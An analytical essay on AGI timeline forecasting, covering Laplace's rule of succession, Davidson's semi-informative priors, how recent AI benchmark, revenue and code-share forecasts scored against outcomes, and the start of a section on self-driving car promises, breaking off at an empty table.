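Seventy years of research without AGI is evidence about how hard AGI is to build, regardless of what anyone predicted. That record is difficult to turn into a base rate, or starting probability, because it contains no successes. Dividing successes by years of research gives 0 ÷ 70, a probability of zero. The same method would have given the aeroplane no chance in 1902, a year before the Wright brothers' first powered flight.

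### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace approached the problem by asking how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen on each of the last N days. He assumed that the sun has a fixed chance, p, of rising on any given day, and that before any observations, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After N sunrises in a row, the average value of p is (N + 1)/(N + 2). After three sunrises, a fourth is therefore 80% likely, whereas dividing the number of sunrises by the number of days would give 100%.

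The same reasoning works for a run of failures. If p is the yearly chance of building AGI, the probability of n failed years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging all values of p, each weighted by that probability, gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of AGI in the next year. This is the success rate over the n failed years plus two imaginary years before the work began, one a success and one a failure.

Most people date the field from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, so 1957 to 2026 counts as seventy years without AGI. Anyone who accepts Brockman's view that OpenAI has already reached AGI would stop the count earlier. With seventy years, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 72 chance that AGI arrives in 2027, and about a 12% chance that it arrives in the ten years from 2027 to 2036.

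Applied in 1956, before any failures, the rule gives AGI an implausibly high 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten. Even Simon, writing in 1960, allowed twenty years. Davidson (2021) points out in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* that the early figures also depend on an arbitrary choice of how long an attempt lasts. If each attempt lasts a month, the chance of AGI in the first ten years is 99%, and if each lasts two years, it is 83%.

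Counting in months instead of years now barely changes the result, giving 12.5% rather than 12.3% for the ten years from 2027. But the initial 50% still inflates the answer, because under Laplace's rule the failures are the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year. People in 1956 already had another reason, since they knew that ambitious research usually takes a long time.

### Davidson's formula

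In his report for Open Philanthropy, where Muehlhauser also worked, Tom Davidson asks what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and received one message a year, saying how much effort was going into AI and that nobody had built AGI yet. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost, which is a stricter definition than "most economically valuable cognitive work".

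His main change is to replace Laplace's 50% with a chosen value. The formula needs three numbers:

- f, the first-trial probability, which is the chance that the first year of work would succeed, judged before the work began;
- n, the number of failed years so far;
- m, the number of years ahead that the forecast covers.

Laplace's two imaginary years become 1/f imaginary years, one of which is still a success. After n real years without success, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(1/f + n).

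The chance that the next year fails is 1 minus that, or (1/f + n − 1)/(1/f + n). If it does fail, n goes up by one, and the chance that the following year also fails is (1/f + n)/(1/f + n + 1). Multiplying m of these fractions together gives the chance that all m years fail. The top of each fraction cancels the bottom of the one before it, which leaves (1/f + n − 1)/(1/f + n + m − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives the result:

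chance of AGI within m years = m / (1/f + n + m − 1)

For the ten years from 2027, with n = 70 and m = 10:

- f = 1/2 gives 10/81, or about 12%, which is Laplace's answer;
- f = 1/100 gives 10/179, or 5.6%;
- f = 1/300 gives 10/379, or 2.6%.

The formula assumes one imaginary success, as Laplace's does. Davidson also tried half a success, which makes each failure reduce the estimate more. With f = 1/300, this lowered his estimate of the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%.

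### Choosing the first-trial probability

Davidson prefers values of f between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. If f is 1/300, someone in 1956 should have given AGI a 25% chance of arriving within a century and a 50% chance within 299 years.

He considered four reference classes and finds ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build the most relevant. He lists 11 successful examples, which took a median of 75 years. Listing only successes overstates the chance of success, the opposite bias from a catalogue of failed predictions, so he lowers his estimate. This class gives him an optimistic value of 1/50 and a conservative one of 1/300.

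Another class is technology that transforms work and society. Davidson assumes this has happened twice in history and infers that f should be below 1/130. A third class, notable mathematical conjectures, has the best data. AI Impacts found that they have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year, but Davidson doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

The last class is other technologies that scientists are now trying to build. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post introducing the work, observed that the same prior should apply to mind reading and fully immersive virtual reality. This is a useful test because applying a high value of f to every such project would imply a great many world-changing inventions each decade. Davidson uses it to argue that f should be below 1/100.

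He calls all of these arguments fairly weak, and f affects the result more than any other input to the formula. Raising it from 1/1000 to 1/50 increases the chance of AGI in the ten years from 2027 from 0.9% to 7.8%. One reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to the report, went further and called the method "useless", arguing that no clear-cut first trial exists and that nobody could sensibly give it a probability.

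Forecasters can partly answer this objection by estimating the chance of success over the first fifty or hundred years and working back to f, without having to picture a first trial. But that estimate is still a guess about how hard AGI looked in 1956, and reasonable people could differ on it by a factor of ten.

### When to start the count

The starting year should be one before which failure gives us very little evidence. Davidson considers 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought in symbols; 1945, when the first digital computer appeared; and 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to a human brain's.

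The starting year could arguably be even later than 2000. *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (Muehlhauser 2015) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that industry had probably invested more in AI in the previous five years than governments had since the field began. Someone who thinks serious work on AI requires large investment might therefore start in 2010. The table gives the chance of AGI from 2027 to 2036 for each starting year.

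| Count starts after | Failed years | f = 1/2 | f = 1/100 | f = 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1650 | 376 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| 1945 | 81 | 10.9% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| 1956 | 70 | 12.3% | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| 2000 | 26 | 27.0% | 7.4% | 3.0% |
| 2010 | 16 | 37.0% | 8.0% | 3.1% |

The starting year matters a great deal only to someone who expected quick success. A person in 1956 with f = 1/300 would have expected decades of failure, so counting more or fewer of those decades makes little difference.

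An ancient year contained far less technical progress than a modern one, so failed years before 1956 should count for less. When Davidson weights each year by measures such as economic growth or population, the whole period before 1956 equals only 139 to 220 modern years. With f = 1/300, including it lowers the ten-year chance from 2.6% to a little under 2%. A sceptic who argued that people have been trying to automate their work since about 5000 BC, and who counted every year equally, would get some 7,000 failed years and a chance of about 0.1%.

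### Counting effort instead of years

Counting years treats 1975, when few people worked on AI, as equal to 2025. Davidson therefore tries two other units, a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI and a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop a single AI system. He uses percentages because nobody knows, even to within a factor of a thousand, how much effort AGI will take.

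When he counts researchers instead of years, he assumes that an ordinary field grows at 4.3% a year, the rate for American research as a whole. If AI had grown at that rate, counting researchers would give the same answer as counting years. But he estimates from the number of published papers that AI has grown at about 11% a year, so each calendar year contains about 2.5 times as many attempts as it would in an ordinary field.

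That makes 25 attempts in the ten years from 2027, after 175 in the past. With f = 1/300, the chance is 25/(300 + 175 + 25 − 1), or 5.0%, compared with 2.6% when counting years. The chance rises by less than a factor of 2.5 because faster growth also means more past failures. Steady growth since 1956, however fast, can't raise the ten-year chance above 10/80, or 12.5%. A higher figure requires growth to speed up or the count to start later.

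A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argued from growth for a much earlier date, but the same argument would have put AGI less than seven years away in 1970 or 1990, so it doesn't help us tell whether the present is any different. The commenter reasoned that if the number of people interested in AI's timing grows exponentially until AGI arrives, half of them will live within one doubling of its arrival, so we should expect to be about that close ourselves. At 11% growth, one doubling takes less than seven years.

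Counting computing power requires more guesswork. An OpenAI study found that over seven years, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given score on an image-recognition test about five and a half times, a 44-fold reduction. Total research effort roughly doubled over that time, so Davidson treats five doublings of computing power as equivalent to one doubling of research effort. With f = 1/300, this gives a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the largest training run by then costs $100 million, and 13% if it costs $100 billion.

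He then averages in three estimates based on biology, such as the computing a human brain does in its first thirty years, and arrives at 15%. Two of those estimates start counting only when a system has used as much computing as a brain does in two weeks, so they include very few failures, which is part of why the figure is so high.

Davidson's estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036, made from the end of 2020, were as follows.

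| Unit | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

His overall estimate was 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%. To reach it, he gave each unit equal initial weight, set aside 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and then adjusted the weights for how well each had predicted the absence of AGI up to 2020. The largest training run in his data was GPT-3, at about $4.6 million, so anyone using the computing figures today would have to recount both past and future attempts.

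### What the method leaves out

Davidson deliberately leaves out what AI systems can do, so a year in which researchers get most of the way to AGI counts the same as a year in which they make no progress. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. His simplest correction was to assume that AGI would not arrive by 2025, which lowered his overall estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. Because 2025 has now passed, 4.6% is the more relevant figure. But it doesn't account for computers now drafting contracts and writing software, so it is probably too low.

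Another objection is that the chance of AGI arriving may not be the same every year. If AGI needs several separate advances, the chance is very low at first and rises as those advances are made, just as a cathedral has no chance of being finished in its first year of construction but a good chance once most of it is built.

Davidson tested how the forecast changes if AGI has many independent parts, each with its own unknown difficulty, while holding the chance of success in the first century at 25%. The chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 rose from 4.2% with one part to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. Needing more parts makes success in the early decades less likely, so more of the 25% falls later.

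That result depends on not knowing how many parts are left. Under Laplace's rule, a single remaining part that had gone unsolved despite 64 years of effort would have had a 20% chance of being solved in those sixteen years. If two independent parts remained, the chance of solving both would be 20% of 20%, or 4%, and with three it would be 0.8%. The objection is therefore strong if someone can name several unsolved problems and show that progress on one won't help with the others. Merely suspecting that such problems exist gives much less reason to lower the estimate.

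### Using the result

Before looking at any evidence about current systems, a reasonable starting probability that AGI arrives in the ten years from 2027 is between 1% and 12%, or about 3% to 5% on Davidson's central assumptions. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing power put their central estimates in the 2030s, so most of the confidence in those forecasts has to come from other evidence. Raising the probability from 5% to 50% would require evidence that is 19 times as probable if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't.

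The formula can also be used to check extreme confidence. Suppose someone cites seventy years of failure to give AGI a 0.1% chance by 2036. With a count from 1956, they would need f to be about 1/10,000, which means believing before the work began that AGI would probably take nearly ten thousand years. Seventy failures barely lower a probability that starts so small, so anyone who gives this figure needs a separate argument that AGI is extraordinarily hard.

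At the other extreme, a forecaster may be 90% sure of AGI by 2036. If the count is in years from 1956, the formula gives at most 12.5%, whatever the value of f. To get 90%, the count would have to start in 2027, with even odds of success in the first year. The forecaster may have good reasons for being so sure, but they have to come from what AI systems can now do and how fast they are improving.

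Muehlhauser found in 2015 that almost no forecaster gave enough detail for others to say which of the forecast's numbers they disputed. When he changed someone's mind about one point, such as how to account for the field's years of low investment, their overall estimate rarely moved. In the formula, such a change has a definite effect. Someone who starts with f = 1/100 and is persuaded to count from 2010 instead of 1956 should move from 5.6% to 8%. They would need another reason to move to 40%.

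## Scoring recent forecasts against what happened

We can't yet score forecasts of AGI in the 2030s, but we can score many shorter-term predictions about AI. These cover test scores, company revenue, the use of AI at work and the share of computer code that AI writes. If forecasters have predicted these things well, we have some reason to listen to them when deciding how far to move from the starting probability. If they have mostly erred in one direction, we should correct for it.

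### How to score a forecast

A forecasting question needs resolution rules, which set out in advance how people will decide the answer. These rules are hard to write for benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, because two tests of the same model can give different scores. FrontierMath, for example, is a set of several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that OpenAI's o3 model scored about 25% in OpenAI's own test but 18.7% in Epoch AI's. A forecast of 22% would have been too low by OpenAI's result and too high by Epoch AI's. Rules can also become unusable after people have made their forecasts. The survey Epoch AI analysed asked whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of how dangerous its models' powers of persuasion are. OpenAI then dropped the category,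 so nobody could score the answers.

For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 1.

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Three years earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked experts and superforecasters (people with accurate records in earlier forecasting contests) about this in a tournament. The probabilities below come from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

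| Forecaster | Probability of gold by 2025 | Brier score | Score if AI had missed gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 | 0.0005 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84 | 0.007 |
| Someone who always says 50% | 50% | (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both groups did much worse than a coin-flipper here, but one bad score doesn't show that a forecaster is bad. Events with a 2.3% probability should happen about once in 43 questions. A forecaster who gave 2.3% to 43 unrelated events, one of which happened, would have an excellent average score of 0.02.

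The Brier score also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes the probability is p but states q has an expected score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest, and so best, when q equals p.

Forecasts are well calibrated when events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 events a 10% chance, about ten of them should occur. Good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. On questions where half the answers are yes, someone who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. Someone who says 90% or 10%, and picks the right side nine times in ten, is just as well calibrated but scores 0.09.

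The answer to many AI forecasting questions is a number, such as a test score, so forecasters give an interval. A forecaster whose 80% intervals contain the right answer only half the time is overconfident. Checking the interval is fairer than checking the central guess, because an outcome of 70% does not refute a forecast of "40%, but anywhere from 15% to 80%".

### The 2022 tournament

The Olympiad question was one of 172 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 experts and superforecasters. When the institute published its accuracy report in September 2025, 38 of the questions had known outcomes. Four of those concerned AI performance, and progress on all four surprised both groups.

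| Test | What it covers | Experts' probability of the outcome | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | Mathematical proofs | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters' four misses are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. A better language model tends to do better on every test, so a forecaster who underestimates the general rate of improvement will be wrong about all of them at once. Multiplying the four probabilities together gives odds of about 1 in 32,000, which would discredit their whole view of AI, but multiplying is valid only if the outcomes are independent. If the four outcomes always came together, the probability of seeing them all could be as high as 2.3%.

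The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. So a general habit of underestimating new technology can't explain their forecasts on AI.

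Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, though the median still didn't clearly beat extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

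### The current expert panel

The institute's current panel, LEAP, began forecasting in 2025. It has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Todd is a member, and some of the forecasts he scores in his October 2026 review are his own.

| Question | Forecast | What has happened |
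|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most of the panel | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2026 | Median expert: 14% | At least 33% soon after the survey closed |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5; public: 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
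| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

LiveCodeBench Pro tests models on hard programming problems, which its operators change over time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The median expert had not expected a score that high until the end of 2030. Todd gives a score of 53% for the end of 2025 but doesn't name the problem set, so the two scores may not be comparable.

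The 33% score is also imprecise. A reader commented on the institute's post that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem is worth almost seven points. The best earlier models had solved one each, but not all the same one, and together they had solved three. The experts' forecasts were clearly too low, but the set is too small to show precisely by how much.

The time horizon question concerns the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the measurements. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest was 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which brought the record within 20 minutes of the experts' forecast for the end of the year, with more than seven months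 to go. Todd had predicted six hours and thinks that is on track.

Todd counts five formal forecasts of his own. Three outcomes fell inside his intervals, and in the other two cases he predicted much slower progress than occurred. He has a stake in the result, because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and a finding that nearly everyone underestimated AI supports that argument. But he reports his errors in both directions. His median forecast of $225 billion for the AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

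He gives two reasons why he underestimated the pace of progress. Progress had sped up in 2024 and he wasn't sure the faster rate would last, so he often predicted a rate halfway between the old one and the new one. He also misjudged how scores rise. If a model's score has doubled from 2% to 4%, the next similar advance may take it from 10% to 20%, but he had tended to expect 12%.

### Forecasters who already expected fast progress

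The survey that Epoch AI analysed was run by the AI Digest, a publication about AI. Around the start of 2025, it asked 421 people, most of them recruited through its newsletter and social media, to predict the state of AI at the end of that year. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, far earlier than the AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey did.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of 80% intervals that held |
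|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |

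This group's benchmark forecasts were mostly close, though too low on Cybench and OSWorld and too high on SWE-bench Verified. Its intervals contained the outcome about as often as they should have. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after publication, and the interval result may not reflect that change. The group's biggest miss was on the companies' revenue, which was nearly twice the median forecast.

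The accuracy of the survey's FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was still open. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it, so the accurate overall figure comes from mixing the two. A group of 15 forecasters on Metaculus overshot by much more. In an early 2025 copy of Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), their forecast was 65.7%, and even its lower quartile, 52%, was well above the outcome.

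### The unsolved mathematics problem

AI Impacts surveys researchers about particular milestones as well as HLMI. According to Todd, the median respondent in the December 2024 round thought AI would not solve a major open problem in mathematics until about 2054. The question gave as an example the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize and of which mathematicians have solved only one.

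LEAP's experts were more optimistic, though they were asked an easier question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.

In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that one of its models had solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In late October Todd wrote that the result "isn't formally validated yet" and that validation could take several years. He also states that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, but the *Economist* article he cites presents this as OpenAI's claim.

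The question therefore can't be scored yet. If mathematicians accept the proof, the survey's median will have been 28 years too late. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a solution by December 2027, so his Brier score would be 0.86. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted one, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". If the proof fails, that won't refute any of these forecasts, although the other results might still settle the survey's question, depending on which problems count as major.

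A forecast can be just as wrong by predicting progress too early. *2025 in AI predictions*, an online collection of forecasts with verdicts, includes Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem during 2025. None did, so his Brier score is 0.36.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* described month by month how AI might develop, with figures for many of the steps. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project compared its own scenario with what had happened, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each figure it estimated a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. The paper estimates the overall pace for 2025 at about 0.65. At that rate, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months.

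The overall figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, and those were mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors averaged by category instead, because they consider computing power less informative than what AI can do with it. That choice is reasonable, and it lowered the overall figure for their own scenario.

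Progress on SWE-bench Verified was the clearest disappointment. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, and its authors put the actual result at 74.5%, achieved by Claude Opus 4.1. That is only about a fifth of the predicted gain. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment, gives the same model 80% and credits a later one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 82% in September, which it calls remarkably close to the forecast. The two assessments use the same benchmark but differ on whether the forecast missed badly or came close, most likely because one counts a single attempt at each problem and the other lets the model make several and choose among them.

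OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the $18 billion predicted in the scenario, but its market value reached $500 billion some months later than predicted.

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues had raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. This doesn't necessarily mean that progress had accelerated, because they had also changed the list of predictions, removing those about benchmarks for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss, and those about computing for late 2025. Their largest error was in public concern about AI, which had barely changed in the survey they were using. They had also expected China's government to merge the country's AI projects by then, and saw no sign that it had.

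The authors' median dates were later than the scenario's, so they expected some slippage, and a pace below 100% does not necessarily mean their forecast was too fast. The grading also does not test the scenario's boldest claim, that AI would go on to automate AI research and far surpass human ability within about a year.

### Amodei's prediction about code

Company leaders rarely attach both a number and a date to their predictions, but Dario Amodei did so in March 2025. He said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and might be writing "essentially all of the code" within a year. Fortune (2025) reported the 90% figure as a claim about all code, whoever produces it, and noted that he expected people would still need to specify what the programs should do.

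The deadline for Amodei's 90% prediction was September 2025, but he hadn't made clear whose code he meant. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* chose the reading most favourable to him, that he meant code at his own company, where AI use was unusually heavy. Seven months after the prediction, the article's author understood that AI was not writing 90% of the code even there, so the prediction missed its deadline on either reading.

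Anthropic's use of AI then grew quickly. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs the company's programming tool, Claude Code, wrote that AI was producing "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code and that he had written none by hand for over two months (reported in Fortune, 2026). Nobody outside the company has confirmed that figure, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gave a lower one, over 80% of the code merged into its products and systems in May. It therefore isn't clear whether even Anthropic has reached 90%.

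There is no good measurement for the world as a whole. *Claim Chowder* (2026), a post on the technology blog Daring Fireball, marked the anniversary of the prediction. Its author had expected to laugh at the prediction, but concluded that AI might well be generating 90% or more of new lines by then. He offered no data to support this impression.

He also noticed a problem with the measure, since it counts programs that nobody would have written without AI. Suppose a programmer writes 100 lines a day, and other people start using AI to produce 900 lines a day of small apps for themselves. AI now writes 90% of the code, but the programmer has as much work as before. Anyone who takes "90% of code" to mean 90% of programmers' work is attributing a much stronger claim to Amodei than he made.

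Todd's rule of thumb, based on cases like this, is that when a company leader says something will happen in six months, it will happen in six to eighteen. Amodei's prediction fits this rule only if we apply the prediction to Anthropic and believe Cherny. Todd derived the rule from claims whose outcomes he already knew, so it needs testing on new ones. The next test is Amodei's Davos claim about software engineering, which Observer reported and which falls due in January 2027.

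### How the choice of forecasts decides the verdict

Judged by public claims alone, people seem to greatly overestimate AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects what it calls the loudest predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five of its eleven, and only one had come true. The failures were Amodei's 90% forecast, Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would soon outperform radiologists. The site names no author on its front page and has language models check its verdicts, but its selection of cases is a larger problem.

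The only successful prediction in the ledger, credited there to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, was that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, which was the panel's worst miss.

Both records can be accurate because they sample different people. A prediction usually gets attention by being more dramatic than what most people expect, while a panel records everyone's answer. Suppose 100 forecasters give dates for a milestone that are spread evenly around the true one, half too early and half too late. If journalists quote only the ten earliest, every quoted forecast will fail, even though the group as a whole was unbiased.

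The score also depends on how the scorer treats claims that are still open. The ledger lists three as "on track", and counting those as successes would raise its rate from one in five to four in eight. *Situational Awareness* (2026) is a scorecard for an essay of the same name, which in 2024 predicted AGI by 2027. It lists three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. Three out of four are successes if the on-track predictions count and the last two groups are left out, but the only settled prediction failed.

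Panels also have selection problems, because somebody has to choose the questions. Benchmarks are popular with question writers because they are easy to score, and AI companies work hard to improve on them. A panel asked mainly about benchmarks will therefore tend to find that AI beat expectations.

### Fast benchmarks, slow economy

Todd and others see a pattern in these results: people underestimate AI's test scores, but those who expect little early effect on the economy turn out to be right. The pattern predates ChatGPT. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned an AI forecasting tournament on Metaculus, and 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers by June 2023. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They had also slightly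 overestimated economic indicators such as the value of technology companies, but that could be chance. Prieto doubted that some of these measures had much to do with AI. For example, the computing questions covered supercomputers that scientists mostly use for simulations.

The benchmark half of the pattern depends on who is forecasting. The 2022 tournament and LEAP underestimated progress. The AI Digest's respondents, who expected AI to advance quickly, were about right for 2025, while *AI 2027* and the small Metaculus group each overestimated progress on at least one benchmark. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that broad panels of experts and superforecasters have underestimated progress. Because one underlying trend moves most of these scores, this evidence amounts to a few independent observations at best. The trend could slow, and the same panels would then overestimate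 progress on everything.

Revenue is an exception to the pattern. It measures what customers will pay for, not test performance, yet forecasters missed it by more than they missed most benchmarks. In the AI Digest survey, they missed partly because the organisers gave them an out-of-date starting figure. Epoch AI calculates that with the right figure, and revenue tripling each year, the forecast would have been $19.2 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion. This doesn't contradict the forecasts about GDP, because revenue can grow very fast and still be small relative to the whole economy.

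Those forecasts have held so far. Todd reports that he and most others expected no large effects on GDP and employment by now, and that there haven't been any. The prediction was correct, but it is a weak test of views about AGI. GDP and total employment normally change slowly, so "no large change" is a safe prediction for almost any two-year period. More importantly, people who expect AGI by 2030 and people who expect it after 2060 mostly made the same prediction. If both groups thought there was about a 95% chance of no large effects by 2026, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the outcome doesn't favor either view. It does count against anyone who predicted mass unemployment by 2026.

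### Whether accuracy on short questions carries over to AGI

Nobody has a record of correctly predicting AGI, because no AGI forecast has yet resolved as correct under rules that both sides accepted beforehand. Sarma and colleagues list this lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The best available substitute is to ask people who did well on short-term questions for their forecasts of AGI.

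Scoring recent forecasts hasn't so far helped much in judging longer-term ones. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters didn't share a view that others could adopt. Epoch AI similarly found that respondents to the AI Digest survey who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmark questions than those who expected it sooner, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

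Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades. Erdil can agree with Lifland about next year's benchmark scores, because much of their disagreement is over how close high scores bring us to a machine that can do whole jobs. Two such forecasters could predict every benchmark equally well until one of them turned out to be wrong about AGI.

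Forecasts could also become less accurate the further ahead they look. Prieto found no sign of this when comparing questions due within a year with those due in about two, but AGI forecasts often look ten or twenty years ahead. A forecaster can do well over one year by extending a trend, which gives no practice in judging when the trend will break.

Short-run scores can still identify badly overconfident forecasters, and they give a reason to distrust an AGI date that depends on benchmarks improving as slowly as the panels expected. They can't show that the people who were right about the benchmarks are also right about the date. The 2022 tournament includes a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he hasn't, their Brier scores will be 0.0001 and 0.0081, too small a difference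 on one question to settle which group understood AI better.

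## Self-driving cars: what was promised, what arrived and when

Self-driving cars allow a longer test of AI forecasts than benchmarks do. In 2012, companies began giving dates for when the cars would arrive, and most of those dates have passed. A working service now exists, so we can measure how late it came and how far it falls short of the promises.

### From desert races to paid rides

In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. No vehicle finished, and the best got a little over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course, and in 2007 six finished a course through a mock town with other traffic. Google started its own project in 2009 and hired some of the leading engineers from these races.

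People had good reason for optimism in the 2010s. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that he had ridden around Palo Alto in one of Google's self-driving cars in about 2014. He said the drive was perfect and that he had thought at the time the product was very close.

Google's project became Waymo, a separate company still backed by Google's parent, Alphabet. In October 2020 Waymo began offering the public rides with nobody at the wheel in part of the Phoenix area. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) credits General Motors' subsidiary Cruise with the first regular service in the centre of a major city, San Francisco. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian for tens of feet after another car hit her, and Cruise was not entirely open about it. GM suspended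 the service late that year and disbanded Cruise in December 2024.

Waymo now leads by a wide margin. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that it operates in 15 American cities. Amazon's Zoox was running a small free service in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco at the start of 2026. Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* (2026) reports that Tesla's robotaxis serve six metropolitan areas, often only a small part of each, and mostly at low speed. In the San Francisco area they still carry a safety driver.

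The table compares some of the best-known promises with what happened.

| Made in | Promise | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
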